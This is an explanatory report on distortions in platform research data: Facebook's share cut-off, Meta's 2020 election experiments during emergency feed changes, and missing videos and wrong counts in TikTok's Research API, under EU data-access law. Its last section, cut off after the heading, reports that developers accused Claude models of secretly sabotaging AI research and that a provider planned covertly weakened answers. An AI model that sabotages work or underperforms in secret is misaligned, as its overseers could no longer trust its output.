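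Facebook then used its own full records to check the effect, which no outsider could have done. Allen and colleagues' *Internal Facebook investigation appendix* (2021) gives the results for 2017 and 2018, based on links that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

| | All links | Links above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 16.2 billion | 38.2 million |
| Links rated false | 37,860 | 8,660 |
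| False links as a share of links | 0.00023% | 0.022% |
| Public shares | 33.7 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Public shares of false links | 30.5 million | 30.3 million |
| False links' share of public shares | 0.091% | 0.185% |

The cut-off removed more than 99% of all links and about half of all public shares, but less than 1% of the public shares of false links. As a result, the proportion of links that were false was nearly a hundred times as high in the dataset as on Facebook, while the proportion of public shares that were of false links was only twice as high.

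The hundredfold figure needs some caution. Bailey and colleagues note that Facebook's fact-checkers concentrate on posts that are already spreading widely. A false article with six shares would probably never have been rated, so the table must undercount false links below the cut-off. The Nielsen comparison avoids this problem because it classifies whole websites regardless of each article's popularity, and it still shows a roughly threefold exaggeration.

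The cut-off can also distort comparisons between countries. A fake story can reach 100 shares more easily in India than in a small country because India has far more people to share it, so the small country will appear to have less fake news. Allen and colleagues suggested dropping the cut-off and relying on noise alone, or giving only the website's name for rarely shared links, which would hide the address of anyone's photo album. They doubted that lowering the cut-off would help much, because most of the distortion in their own data appeared between cut-offs of zero and one share.

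### How a cut-off can create a trend

The cut-off's effect varies over time, because Facebook's ranking of posts in the feed partly determines which links reach 100 shares. It can therefore distort trends, which a constant bias would leave intact.

Suppose users in an imaginary country post 1,000 links every month. In January, 50 of them get 1,000 public shares each, 200 get 80 each, and 750 get 10 each. In February, Facebook changes its ranking to show people fewer of the biggest stories and more medium-sized ones. Users still post the same kinds of links, but the top 50 now get 840 shares each and the middle 200 get 120 each.

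| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Links posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total public shares | 73,500 | 73,500 |
| Links in the dataset | 50 | 250 |
| Public shares in the dataset | 50,000 | 66,000 |

Neither the number of links nor the amount of sharing had changed, but a researcher who sees only the dataset would conclude that links had grown fivefold and sharing by about a third. If ten of the top 50 links were false and none of the others were, false links would fall from 20% of the dataset to 4%, and the researcher might credit a fact-checking campaign that happened to start in February. If Facebook later reversed the ranking change, the dataset would show a drop in sharing and a sharp rise in the proportion of false links.

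Giglietto found a pattern in the real data that looks like this effect. His *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines monthly numbers of links, shares and comments in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. The countries differed in their elections, news media and experience of the pandemic, yet their trends were nearly identical. Among the ten countries with the most shares, only India and to some extent Argentina departed from the common curve, and a known gap in the 2019 data explained that. Shares and comments peaked in February and March 2020. Most of the rise was part of a trend that began in mid-2019, before COVID-19 emerged, although a researcher could easily attribute the peak to the pandemic.

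He attributes the common pattern to changes in Facebook's ranking, which had begun to favor what the company called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares. These changes reached many countries and altered the chance that a link would pass the cut-off. Leaked internal documents about the ranking are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since a worldwide change in how people used Facebook could have produced the same pattern across countries. Distinguishing the two explanations would require monthly counts of the links below the cut-off, which only Facebook has.

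Rossi and colleagues had the same difficulty in Europe. The number of news links in the dataset fell in Germany, France and Italy between 2019 and 2022. People might have been posting fewer links, or Facebook's decision in 2020 to favor original reporting might have kept links from smaller sites below 100 shares. The researchers could not tell which, and they called the cut-off the dataset's major limitation. Untrustworthy sites supplied 14% of Italian links in 2019 and 22% in 2022, while their share of views stayed broadly stable. Link counts are more sensitive to the cut-off than views are, because a link that gains its hundredth share adds a whole link to the total but very few views. The cut-off distorted Facebook's own figures much more for links than for shares for the same reason.

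One way to avoid the problem is to study only links far above the cut-off. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, did this with 130,448 US news links that averaged about 138,000 shares each. They estimated that each additional share went with about 70 additional views in the second quarter of 2019 and 46 in the third quarter of 2020. In that later quarter, which Meta's joint election studies also covered, Facebook was adjusting its feed before the presidential election. Links moving across the 100-share cut-off can hardly explain the drop, but such a study can describe only very popular links. Meta has since extended the dataset to about 68 million links and to October 2022, but has kept the cut-off.

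## Emergency feed changes during Meta's 2020 election experiments

Even accurate data can mislead researchers if the company changes its platform during a study. In the months around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a team of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users while Meta was also using emergency measures to slow the spread of false and violent posts. The dispute is over whether the Facebook feed in the experiments was the one people normally see. Nobody has shown that the data from the experiments was wrong.

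### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Meta's researchers proposed the project in early 2020 to Social Science One, the consortium that had arranged access to Facebook's link-sharing data. Two of the consortium's committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, agreed to lead the academic side. They chose 15 colleagues, most of them from the consortium's committees. According to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, Meta had no say in whom they picked.

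The two teams designed the studies together, but Meta held the raw data. Its staff wrote the code that turned platform records into tables, and they ran most of the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, looked at results over shared screens and, where possible, repeated analyses inside Meta's systems on data without personal identifiers. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the questionnaires.

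The project had several safeguards. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Each paper's academic lead authors had the final say over its text. Meta could request changes before publication only to protect private or confidential information or to meet legal obligations. Meta paid the project's costs. The academics took no money for their work, though nine of the 17 declared that they had received research funding from the company. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had access to the project's meetings and documents.

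These safeguards limited what the researchers and Meta could do with the results. They did not require Meta to keep the platform unchanged during the experiments or to register the changes it made.

### The feed experiment

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The one that later drew criticism, by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues in *Science*, tested what happens when Facebook and Instagram stop ranking posts by algorithm. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the method. In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. It then randomly assigned those who agreed either to keep the algorithmic feed or to see the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and participants answered five surveys.

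The volunteers differed from typical users. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from the feed, 193,880 people consented, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The experiment's control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly US user.

On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the proportion of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the proportion from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People given the chronological feed also spent much less time on both platforms. But the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

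The paper concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarization. Readers could also conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content, since switching it off increased the amount they saw.

### What Meta changed during the experiment

Facebook had prepared 63 "break the glass" measures for use if the election led to unrest. On September 22, 2020, two days before the experiment began, its policy chief, Nick Clegg, told USA Today that the company had contingency plans but would not discuss them.

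González-Bailón and colleagues later pieced together a timeline from a leaked congressional memo, press reports and a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. These are some of the changes most likely to have affected the algorithmic feed:

| Date in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|
| September 24 | Experiment begins |
| October 9 | Facebook slows the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that may carry misinformation |
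| October 12 | It demotes political videos from low-quality news pages |
| November 5 | It demotes posts with keywords about voter fraud, and posts by users who repeatedly shared misinformation |
| November 7 | It demotes low-quality news publishers and boosts high-quality ones |
| November 30 | It stops demoting posts with the voter-fraud keywords |
| December 3 | It stops demoting users who repeatedly shared misinformation |
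| December 10 | It ends the demotions and boosts based on news quality |
| December 23 | Experiment ends |

The control group's feed therefore changed several times in 13 weeks. Facebook ranked news publishers by quality for only about a third of the experiment, though this was probably the measure with the most direct effect on untrustworthy news. Other measures did not involve ranking. For example, Facebook limited how many people a user could invite to a group and froze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech. Those measures could also have affected what people saw in a chronological feed.

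### Measuring the fall in untrustworthy news

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the feed had changed. They used Facebook's link-sharing dataset, which had earlier left out half of US users, to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets in the year around the experiment. They classed an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, scored its factual reporting as mixed or worse. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% below its usual level. Using NewsGuard's ratings instead gave similar results.

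This is evidence that the feed changed, but it does not isolate the effect of the emergency measures. News consumption also changes around an election, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims after the vote might have affected their estimate. Their study period does not closely match the timeline of the measures, because Facebook ended the news-quality measure in December and did not restore it until January 13. The dataset's 100-share cut-off could also distort the estimate, though probably only slightly.

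Their figure can be used to check how much of the original result might be due to the emergency measures. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological feed scores 100, the algorithmic feed scores 59.1. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's score by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the usual algorithm would have scored 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after November 3. If the cut applied only to those days, the usual algorithm would have scored about 68.

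By this rough calculation, the usual algorithm would still have shown 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so a 24% cut is too small to account for the whole difference. The calculation is inconclusive, though, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the experiment's researchers counted posts from sources that Facebook's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods.

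The calculation also assumes that the feed was normal until election day, but other evidence suggests it was not. González-Bailón and colleagues tracked posts that US users had reshared at least 100 times. In early July, those that fact-checkers had rated false received about 50 million views a day. Just before the election, that number was close to zero. It jumped the day after the vote, fell again later in November and rose in December as Facebook withdrew its measures.

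One would expect political falsehoods to become more common as an election approaches, so the researchers think stricter moderation is the simplest explanation for the decline. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this without a full record of what Facebook did. The number of widely shared posts from untrustworthy sources also fell before the election, though less sharply, and this category is closer to the one in the feed experiment. If Facebook was already suppressing such content in October, the usual algorithm's advantage over the chronological feed could be smaller than 22%, or zero.

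Giglietto and Marino also used Facebook's dataset in their study of widely shared links, and they found a related change in the reach of reliable news. Among links with the same number of shares and clicks and equally partisan audiences, each extra point on NewsGuard's 100-point reliability scale was associated with about 31,500 more views in the second quarter of 2020. This rose to about 41,100 in the last quarter of 2020 and 58,200 in the first quarter of 2021. It peaked at 76,900 in the second quarter of 2021, after Facebook had ended most of the emergency measures on the timeline. The feed was clearly changing, but the emergency measures can explain only part of the pattern.

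### Replies from the authors, Meta and the journal

*Science* published the criticism on September 26, 2024, with a reply from the original authors and an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Journals often post such criticism beneath the original paper. The editors wanted a more prominent caveat on this paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

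The original authors agreed that readers should not apply their results to other versions of the algorithm. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood. Their 2023 paper had already warned that a different ranking system might give different results. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that it did not report the 63 emergency measures. Readers could not have learned from the warning that the algorithm had changed during the experiment.

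What Meta told its academic partners is less clear. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* describes two accounts given to Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said Facebook had publicly stated that it changed its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this widely.

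Both accounts can be true, because people can know that a company has emergency measures without knowing what they do or when they apply. The academics on the González-Bailón paper asked Meta for more details and did not get them. Meta said that publicity could make the measures less effective in the future and help people who wanted to get around them. That is a plausible reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from research partners, who could have analyzed the dates in confidence.

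Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its algorithm temporarily because it knows researchers are watching. They do not show that Meta did so, and the timeline suggests otherwise. Facebook planned the measures as a response to possible election violence, applied them far beyond the experiment's participants and withdrew many of them while the experiment was still running. If Meta had been trying to make its algorithm look good, it would have had reason to keep them in place until the experiment ended on December 23.

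### What the criticism leaves standing

Because the experiment assigned people at random and both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, it still gives a fair estimate of how the chronological feed differed from the algorithmic feed Facebook was running, even though emergency measures changed the control group's feed. That estimate is an average over several versions of the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the changing control condition affects the study's validity. They are right if the study is about Facebook's algorithm in general, which is how many readers understood it.

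The finding on polarization is also hard to apply to ordinary times. The emergency measures demoted hate speech and incitement as well as false news. If the usual feed contained more of that material, switching to a chronological feed might have calmed people more than it did in the experiment, and would have added less untrustworthy content. The experiment can't show whether these differences would have been large enough to change people's political views.

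The experiments would have had limits even without the emergency measures. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, especially during a presidential campaign. People with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still algorithmic, so the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone switched. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials are poorly suited to studying society-wide outcomes such as polarization because users influence one another.

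### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* in July 2023, more than a year before the dispute over the emergency measures. He had observed over 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other researchers should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Meta, however, stated in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Meta, 2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

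Wagner explained his reasons in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics controlled the research design and interpretation, but only within limits that Meta set. Meta paid for the project and kept the raw data. It let the academics test existing options, such as a chronological feed, but not invent new features that might reduce polarization.

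Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The early headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's recommendation was strategic. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyze than the project's larger descriptive studies and top journals favor them.

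Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, academics asked for data on who was connected to whom on Facebook, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible and that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Either way, this arrangement works badly for emergency measures, because outsiders can't ask a precise question about a change they haven't heard of.

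### Results since 2024

The project has continued to publish findings from the same election period. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had previously seen the most of it.

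Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney raises the same objection to this study in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The control group used a feed that Meta had already cleaned up, so the experiment tested only the effect of removing more. The experiment also removed few posts, about three of the 250 that a Facebook user saw each day. If the emergency measures had cut such posts by 24%, an ordinary feed would have contained about four to remove. Removing four would still be a small change, so the emergency measures alone probably do not explain why the researchers found no effect. Rizoiu also notes that the study could count only sources that Facebook's fact-checkers had caught.

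Nobody can now repeat these experiments under the original conditions. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the Bergeron-Boutin team acknowledges that the intervention it tested is no longer possible there. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the project the high point of social science on social media, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies. He wants regulators to require platforms to measure and disclose their own effects.

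Other researchers have worked without the platform's permission. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an independent experiment with 4,965 active X users in 2023, in which the algorithmic feed shifted political views and the effect persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. If Facebook's algorithm had a similarly lasting effect, switching it off for three months in 2020 would not have revealed it, because the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed. The X result does not contradict the Meta one, since the platform, year and algorithm were different. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025), co-written by Tucker, who co-led the Meta project, discusses a study that reranked posts in users' feeds without the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give.

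## TikTok's Research API: missing videos, wrong counts and the legal duty to supply data

TikTok launched its Research API in 2023 and opened it to European researchers that July. Approved researchers can search for videos by keyword, hashtag or account, or request particular videos by ID number. For each video they receive a record that includes its views, likes, comments and shares. They can send 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos.

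TikTok's Research API is easier to check than Facebook's link-sharing dataset was, because TikTok's website publicly shows the same videos and counts. According to TikTok's documentation, new videos can take 48 hours to appear in the API, view counts can lag by up to ten days, and creators who are under 18 or registered in Canada are left out. A missing video or a slightly low count is therefore not always a fault.

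### View counts during the 2024 European elections

From April 2024 until two weeks after the European Parliament elections in June, Philipp Darius of the Hertie School in Berlin and his colleagues collected social media posts by about 400 political parties. Darius (2024) recounts in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* that some of the TikTok figures looked wrong when the team read through them. The researchers then scraped the public pages of a random sample of the parties' videos and compared the counts there with the figures they had collected.

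The API's view and share counts were far too low. Its comment counts were too high because they included the number of times users had saved the video. Its like counts were nearly right, and TikTok employees told the team they had fixed those counts after earlier complaints from researchers.

Darius reported the problem to TikTok, the German regulator and the European Commission. TikTok promised to fix it, and by July 2024 a new comparison found only marginal differences. The company did not publicly explain the cause. Darius suspected that the API was reading from an outdated or incorrect database. He advised anyone who had collected TikTok data between March and July to collect it again, and he urged TikTok to warn its users.

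If he was right about an outdated database, the error would have been worst for new videos, because the old copy would have included most of the views of a video posted last year but almost none of the views of one posted last week. A party that campaigned mainly in the final weeks would then have looked unpopular compared with one that started early.

A second audit found the same fault outside politics. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams compared the API with the website, one using videos about tobacco and the other using videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, all four counts differed significantly from the website's in both sets. View counts were the least accurate, and the API regularly returned numbers several orders of magnitude too low. Pearson, who works for the anti-tobacco nonprofit Truth Initiative, later reported in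 *Why Platform Data is Essential to Public Health Efforts in Tobacco Control* (2025) that the vast majority of videos were missing more than 90% of their views, and that one was missing more than 5 million.

The two teams used separate access accounts, so a fault in one team's account can't explain the result. But both teams checked the API against TikTok's website, so they could not have noticed a count that was wrong in both.

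### Fourteen comedians, counted three ways

Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, compared the API's data with other records of videos that 14 British and American comedians posted from 2020 to 2022. They bought data from Analisa.io, a commercial analytics service, in March 2023, checked it by hand against TikTok's website between April and July, and queried the API in April 2024. They report that the hand check found 6,373 videos, but their figures for individual creators add up to 6,332.

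| Creators | Videos found by hand, 2023 | Videos from the API, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| @spencewuah | 449 | 2,346 |
| @jeremylynch and @adamw | 1,318 | 1,424 |
| The other 11 | 4,565 | 4,114 |
| Total | 6,332 | 7,884 |

The API returned more videos overall, but the whole surplus came from one account. For 11 of the 14 creators, it returned fewer videos, by about 10% in total. Creators may have deleted the missing videos in the months between the two collections.

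Deletion can't explain the extra videos from @spencewuah. The hand check started from the purchased Analisa.io data, which listed only 457 videos for that account, so it may have missed any videos absent from that data. The API could also have returned videos that belonged to someone else, since Darius found errors in how it matched account names, as did Pearson and colleagues. Bai and Gu's published figures do not show which explanation is right.

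They also compared the counts for videos that appeared in both the API data and the hand check. They estimated with a statistical model that the API's view counts were about 15% lower than those from the hand check, even though the API data was newer and a video's views should only grow. April 2024 falls within the period when the other researchers found that view counts were too low. The shortfall was much smaller than the 90% Pearson described. That would make sense if the API was using an old database, because even the newest of these videos were more than a year old.

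The API's comment counts were higher, averaging 4,240 per video compared with 3,376. The later collection date and TikTok's inclusion of saves in the comment counts could both have contributed. The API's share counts were about twice as high, which is harder to explain because Darius had found share counts too low in the same months.

The API was also the only one of the three sources to supply video transcripts, but it had them for only about 10% of the videos. Coverage ranged from none for three British creators to 23% for another, so a study based on the transcripts would leave out some comedians entirely.

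### One in eight donated videos

Researchers noticed early on that the API returned fewer videos than they requested. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, expected more than a million videos and received 577,517. According to TikTok's documentation, a response can fall short if some of the selected videos are private or deleted. This explanation was plausible, since the shortfall was in line with losses on other social networks. But the researchers could not test it because they had no list of the videos they should have received.

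Other gaps were obvious. In *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers*, Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler (2024) describe hashtag searches that produced a server error for every date between March 2021 and July 2022, so they could not study the reaction on TikTok to the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling of June 2022. They reported the error on October 21, 2024, and had received no reply when they published their account on November 15.

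To find videos that the API silently omits, researchers need a list of videos that definitely existed. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, used TikTok histories that volunteers had donated to researchers, which contained links to about 260,000 videos. The team requested each video from the API, and 70,239 requests failed. The API gave no reasons, so the team scraped the pages of the missing videos to see which were still public.

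Some failures came from a bug in how the API handled requests for multiple videos. If one of the 100 videos in a request was no longer public, the API sometimes also failed to return others that were still public. The researchers regrouped the videos and then began requesting the remaining 32,000 or so individually, each on two consecutive days. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, this would have taken 64 days. The outcomes below are approximate because the report gives most of them as rounded percentages.

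| Outcome for videos that failed at first | Share | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, private or visible only to friends | 36% | 25,300 |
| Returned after further attempts | 18% | 12,400 |
| Public but missing, from Canadian creators or advertisers | 25% | 17,600 |
| Public but missing, with no known reason | 21% | 14,700 |

The last two rows together make up 12.46% of all the donated links, or about 14% of the videos that were still public. Both figures include videos that the team had not finished rechecking. When the researchers stopped testing videos one by one to write their report, they had confirmed 18,961 missing videos, about 7% of the donated links.

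TikTok had disclosed that the API excluded Canadian creators, but not that it excluded advertisements, almost 10,000 of which were missing. The API also left out 32 videos that TikTok itself had published. One of these, in which its chief executive responded to the US bill to ban the app, had more than 30 million views. Some of the videos missing without explanation may have come from creators under 18, but spot checks suggested that age was not the only reason.

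The API also returned nothing for 163 accounts that each had at least five videos among the donated links. Ninety were registered in Canada. Several of the other 73 listed another region but belonged to Canadians, so TikTok may have been applying its Canadian rule in a way that outsiders could not see.

In a second test, the team recorded the first 100 videos that TikTok recommended in Germany each day for a week in May 2025, without logging in. The researchers picked ten videos at random from each of 339 creators and requested them from the API, leaving out Canadian creators and videos less than three days old. The API returned all ten videos for 69.3% of the creators and none for five of them (1.5%), including the British newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers.

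Entrena-Serrano and colleagues sent examples and an advance copy of their report to TikTok. The company agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the gaps when the report came out in June 2025.

### The limits of donated links and scraped pages

A donated history is a good reference because it records what someone watched, independently of the Research API. But the volunteers are not a random sample of users, and the list contains only what TikTok chose to show them. Many of the links are also old, so some of the videos may no longer be public. Before scraping, the AI Forensics team could have concluded that 27% of the videos were missing, when more than a third of those were no longer public.

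Scraping has different biases from the API. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran the same searches in August 2025 through the API and through Apify, a commercial scraping service. For hashtags, the API returned about 442,000 videos and Apify about 10,000, and no video appeared in both sets. Apify collects what TikTok displays on its hashtag and search pages, which tends to be popular videos from the past several years. In its default mode, the API starts with the newest videos and works backward. Its results for the keyword "fyp", a tag people add in the hope of being recommended, covered only six minutes of posts.

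Each tool may have returned a different part of TikTok, so the lack of overlap does not prove that the API was missing anything. To test for missing videos, a researcher has to request a known video by its ID, as the AI Forensics team did.

The API's "random" option did not solve the problem. It returned only about a tenth as many videos as Jeon and colleagues requested because it stopped after the first page of results, a limit that TikTok's documentation did not mention. None of the videos it returned appeared in the default mode's results. Outsiders can't tell whether the selection is random without TikTok's complete records.

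A delay between recording posts and requesting them through the API can also make the API seem less complete than it is. Bekavac and Mayer used test accounts to record what TikTok users see, and could retrieve only about 75% of the posts from early 2025 through the API. By March 4, 2025, only 76.7% of those posts were still online, so deletions and privacy changes could account for most of the missing posts. The API still gives an incomplete picture of what people saw in their feeds.

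AI Forensics also set up a public dashboard that requests ten videos known to be missing from the API every day. The team chose widely viewed videos, including some by Taylor Swift. Most of the ten stayed unavailable during the first month. Researchers whose own requests fail can check the dashboard to see whether others have the same problem, and it would also show if TikTok made a repair without announcing it. The dashboard can't measure how many videos are missing overall, because the team picked these ten for being missing. TikTok could also restore those ten and leave the rest unavailable.

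### How many known videos to check

A researcher who wants to know whether an API has gaps can request videos that are known to be public. Suppose a share *f* of all videos is missing at random. The API returns any one video with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that it returns all *n* of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one in eight videos is missing, checking 20 videos has a 93% chance (1 − 0.875²⁰) of finding at least one gap. If 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. That many checks would be slow by hand, but a program can cover 300 videos in three API requests.

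Wrong counts are easier to catch when they affect most videos. Even if only half of the API's view counts had been wrong in the spring of 2024, a researcher who compared the counts for six videos with those on TikTok's website would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one error. Anyone using the API could have done this in a few minutes.

The formula fails for TikTok because the gaps were not random. In the German test, 69.3% of creators had all ten videos available. If videos had gone missing independently of one another, about 3.6% of them would have been missing, because 0.964¹⁰ is about 0.693. The chance that all ten of a creator's videos were missing would then be 0.036¹⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁵. All ten were missing for five of the 339 creators, so something was excluding whole accounts.

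When faults affect whole accounts, the number of accounts in the test matters more than the number of videos. If 1% of accounts are missing, a researcher who checks one video from each of 300 accounts has a 95% chance of noticing, but one who checks ten videos from each of 30 accounts has a 26% chance. The positive control on Twitter's Academic API had the same weakness, since its 3,400 tweets came from only ten accounts.

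More checks don't help if the researcher has no known items of the kind that is missing. Checking a thousand videos from news organizations would not reveal missing advertisements. Pearson reports that in early 2024 Meta's Content Library left out accounts that required viewers to be at least 18, so it contained only 12 of the 40 tobacco brand accounts his team looked for. A test using only accounts without age restrictions would not have detected this gap.

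Deletions also affect some subjects more than others. Bekavac and Mayer collected TikTok posts around the German election, and when they last looked, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. They could measure this only because they had saved the posts as they appeared. A check should therefore include the kinds of accounts and posts the study is about, and the researcher should record them before they can disappear.

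### What EU law requires

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to supply publicly accessible data without undue delay for research that helps to identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. It sets no standard for accuracy or completeness and does not require platforms to announce errors or document changes.

The meaning of "publicly accessible" is also unsettled, which affects several of TikTok's exclusions. In *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the law firm Slaughter and May describes public data as data shown on a platform's public interface, such as a post's like or comment count. By that definition, a Canadian creator's video that anyone in Germany can watch is public data, and so is an advertisement with its own page. TikTok has a clearer reason to withhold videos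 by minors, whose privacy needs more protection.

On October 29, 2025, a delegated act (detailed rules the Commission adopts under the main law) opened a separate route for vetted researchers to request non-public data. The first requests took time to arrange. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), officials met the platforms on May 19, 2026, to help launch them.

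In principle, a vetted researcher could use this route to ask TikTok how many videos match a search, to help check whether the API's results are complete. However, TikTok would still be supplying both the total and the results being checked against it. The new route also does not directly correct the public counts in the Research API.

Darius argues that an independent body should test the data platforms provide. He points out that a research API brings in no revenue, so without a credible threat of fines, a company has little reason to assign engineers to it. Volunteers found the faults in TikTok's API, but he doubts they can do all the testing.

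### Enforcement against TikTok, Meta and X

On October 24, 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission reasoned that the companies may have introduced burdensome procedures and tools for requesting data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

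The Commission therefore treats poor data as relevant to the duty to give access, although the Act doesn't mention accuracy. But its criticism, as summarized, concerns the procedures and tools that lead to poor data, so it doesn't settle whether a platform would break the law if its API were easy to use but returned wrong view counts for several months.

*When Research APIs Close the Door*, an account by the Slovak research institute KInIT, reports that its researchers applied for TikTok's Research API and, after a long wait, were given access to the company's Virtual Compute Environment instead. In this more restricted system, researchers run their analysis on TikTok's servers. The KInIT team's login details did not work at first. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues add that TikTok can monitor all research in this environment and that its employees review larger queries before releasing the results.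 TikTok could therefore see when a researcher was using the environment to check its data.

Preliminary findings do not establish a breach. Verdict reports that the companies could examine the Commission's files, reply in writing and change their practices. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only easier ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision on researcher access at either Meta or TikTok.

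The case against X is further along. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine, which was partly for breaches over researcher access. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied on September 24, 2026, to support X in the case, which was still pending. The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine in court.

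### Whether the law protects independent checks

Researchers needed data from TikTok's public pages to show that its Research API gave wrong counts and left out videos. Darius's team had to scrape those pages to compare the counts systematically, and the AI Forensics team had to scrape them to tell deleted videos from those the API had failed to return. But platforms' terms often prohibit scraping, and the Digital Services Act does not expressly give researchers a right to do it.

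Bekavac and Mayer note that some platforms meet their obligations under Article 40(12) partly by letting researchers scrape. But a researcher limited to an API can't use that API to check its own data. Data donation avoids some of the legal difficulty because users hand over their own records, but the researcher still can't tell which missing videos are public.

The decision against X offers researchers some indirect protection, because the Commission objected to the company's ban on collecting public data independently. If the General Court upholds that part of the decision, other large platforms will find it harder to defend a complete ban on scraping by eligible researchers. Such a ruling might not protect people who study subjects outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, or stop a platform from making its pages technically difficult to scrape. X, for example, now requires visitors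 to log in to see most content.

Darius wants the law to require platforms to make their services scrapable, at least for registered researchers. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues want the Commission to protect researchers who scrape and to consider scraping too. The Commission would then have its own record to compare with the data platforms supply, and researchers would no longer bear all the legal risk of collecting one.

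## Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 and the later claims of sabotage

Researchers could check TikTok's API against the counts on its public pages, but users of a closed AI model have no public record to check its answers against. A provider can therefore weaken some answers without any visible sign. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would do this with its new model, Claude Fable 5, but it dropped the secrecy within two days. In November, developers accused Claude models of secretly sabotaging AI research. Anthropic denied the accusation, and the only controlled test so far has not confirmed it.

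### The limit in the system card

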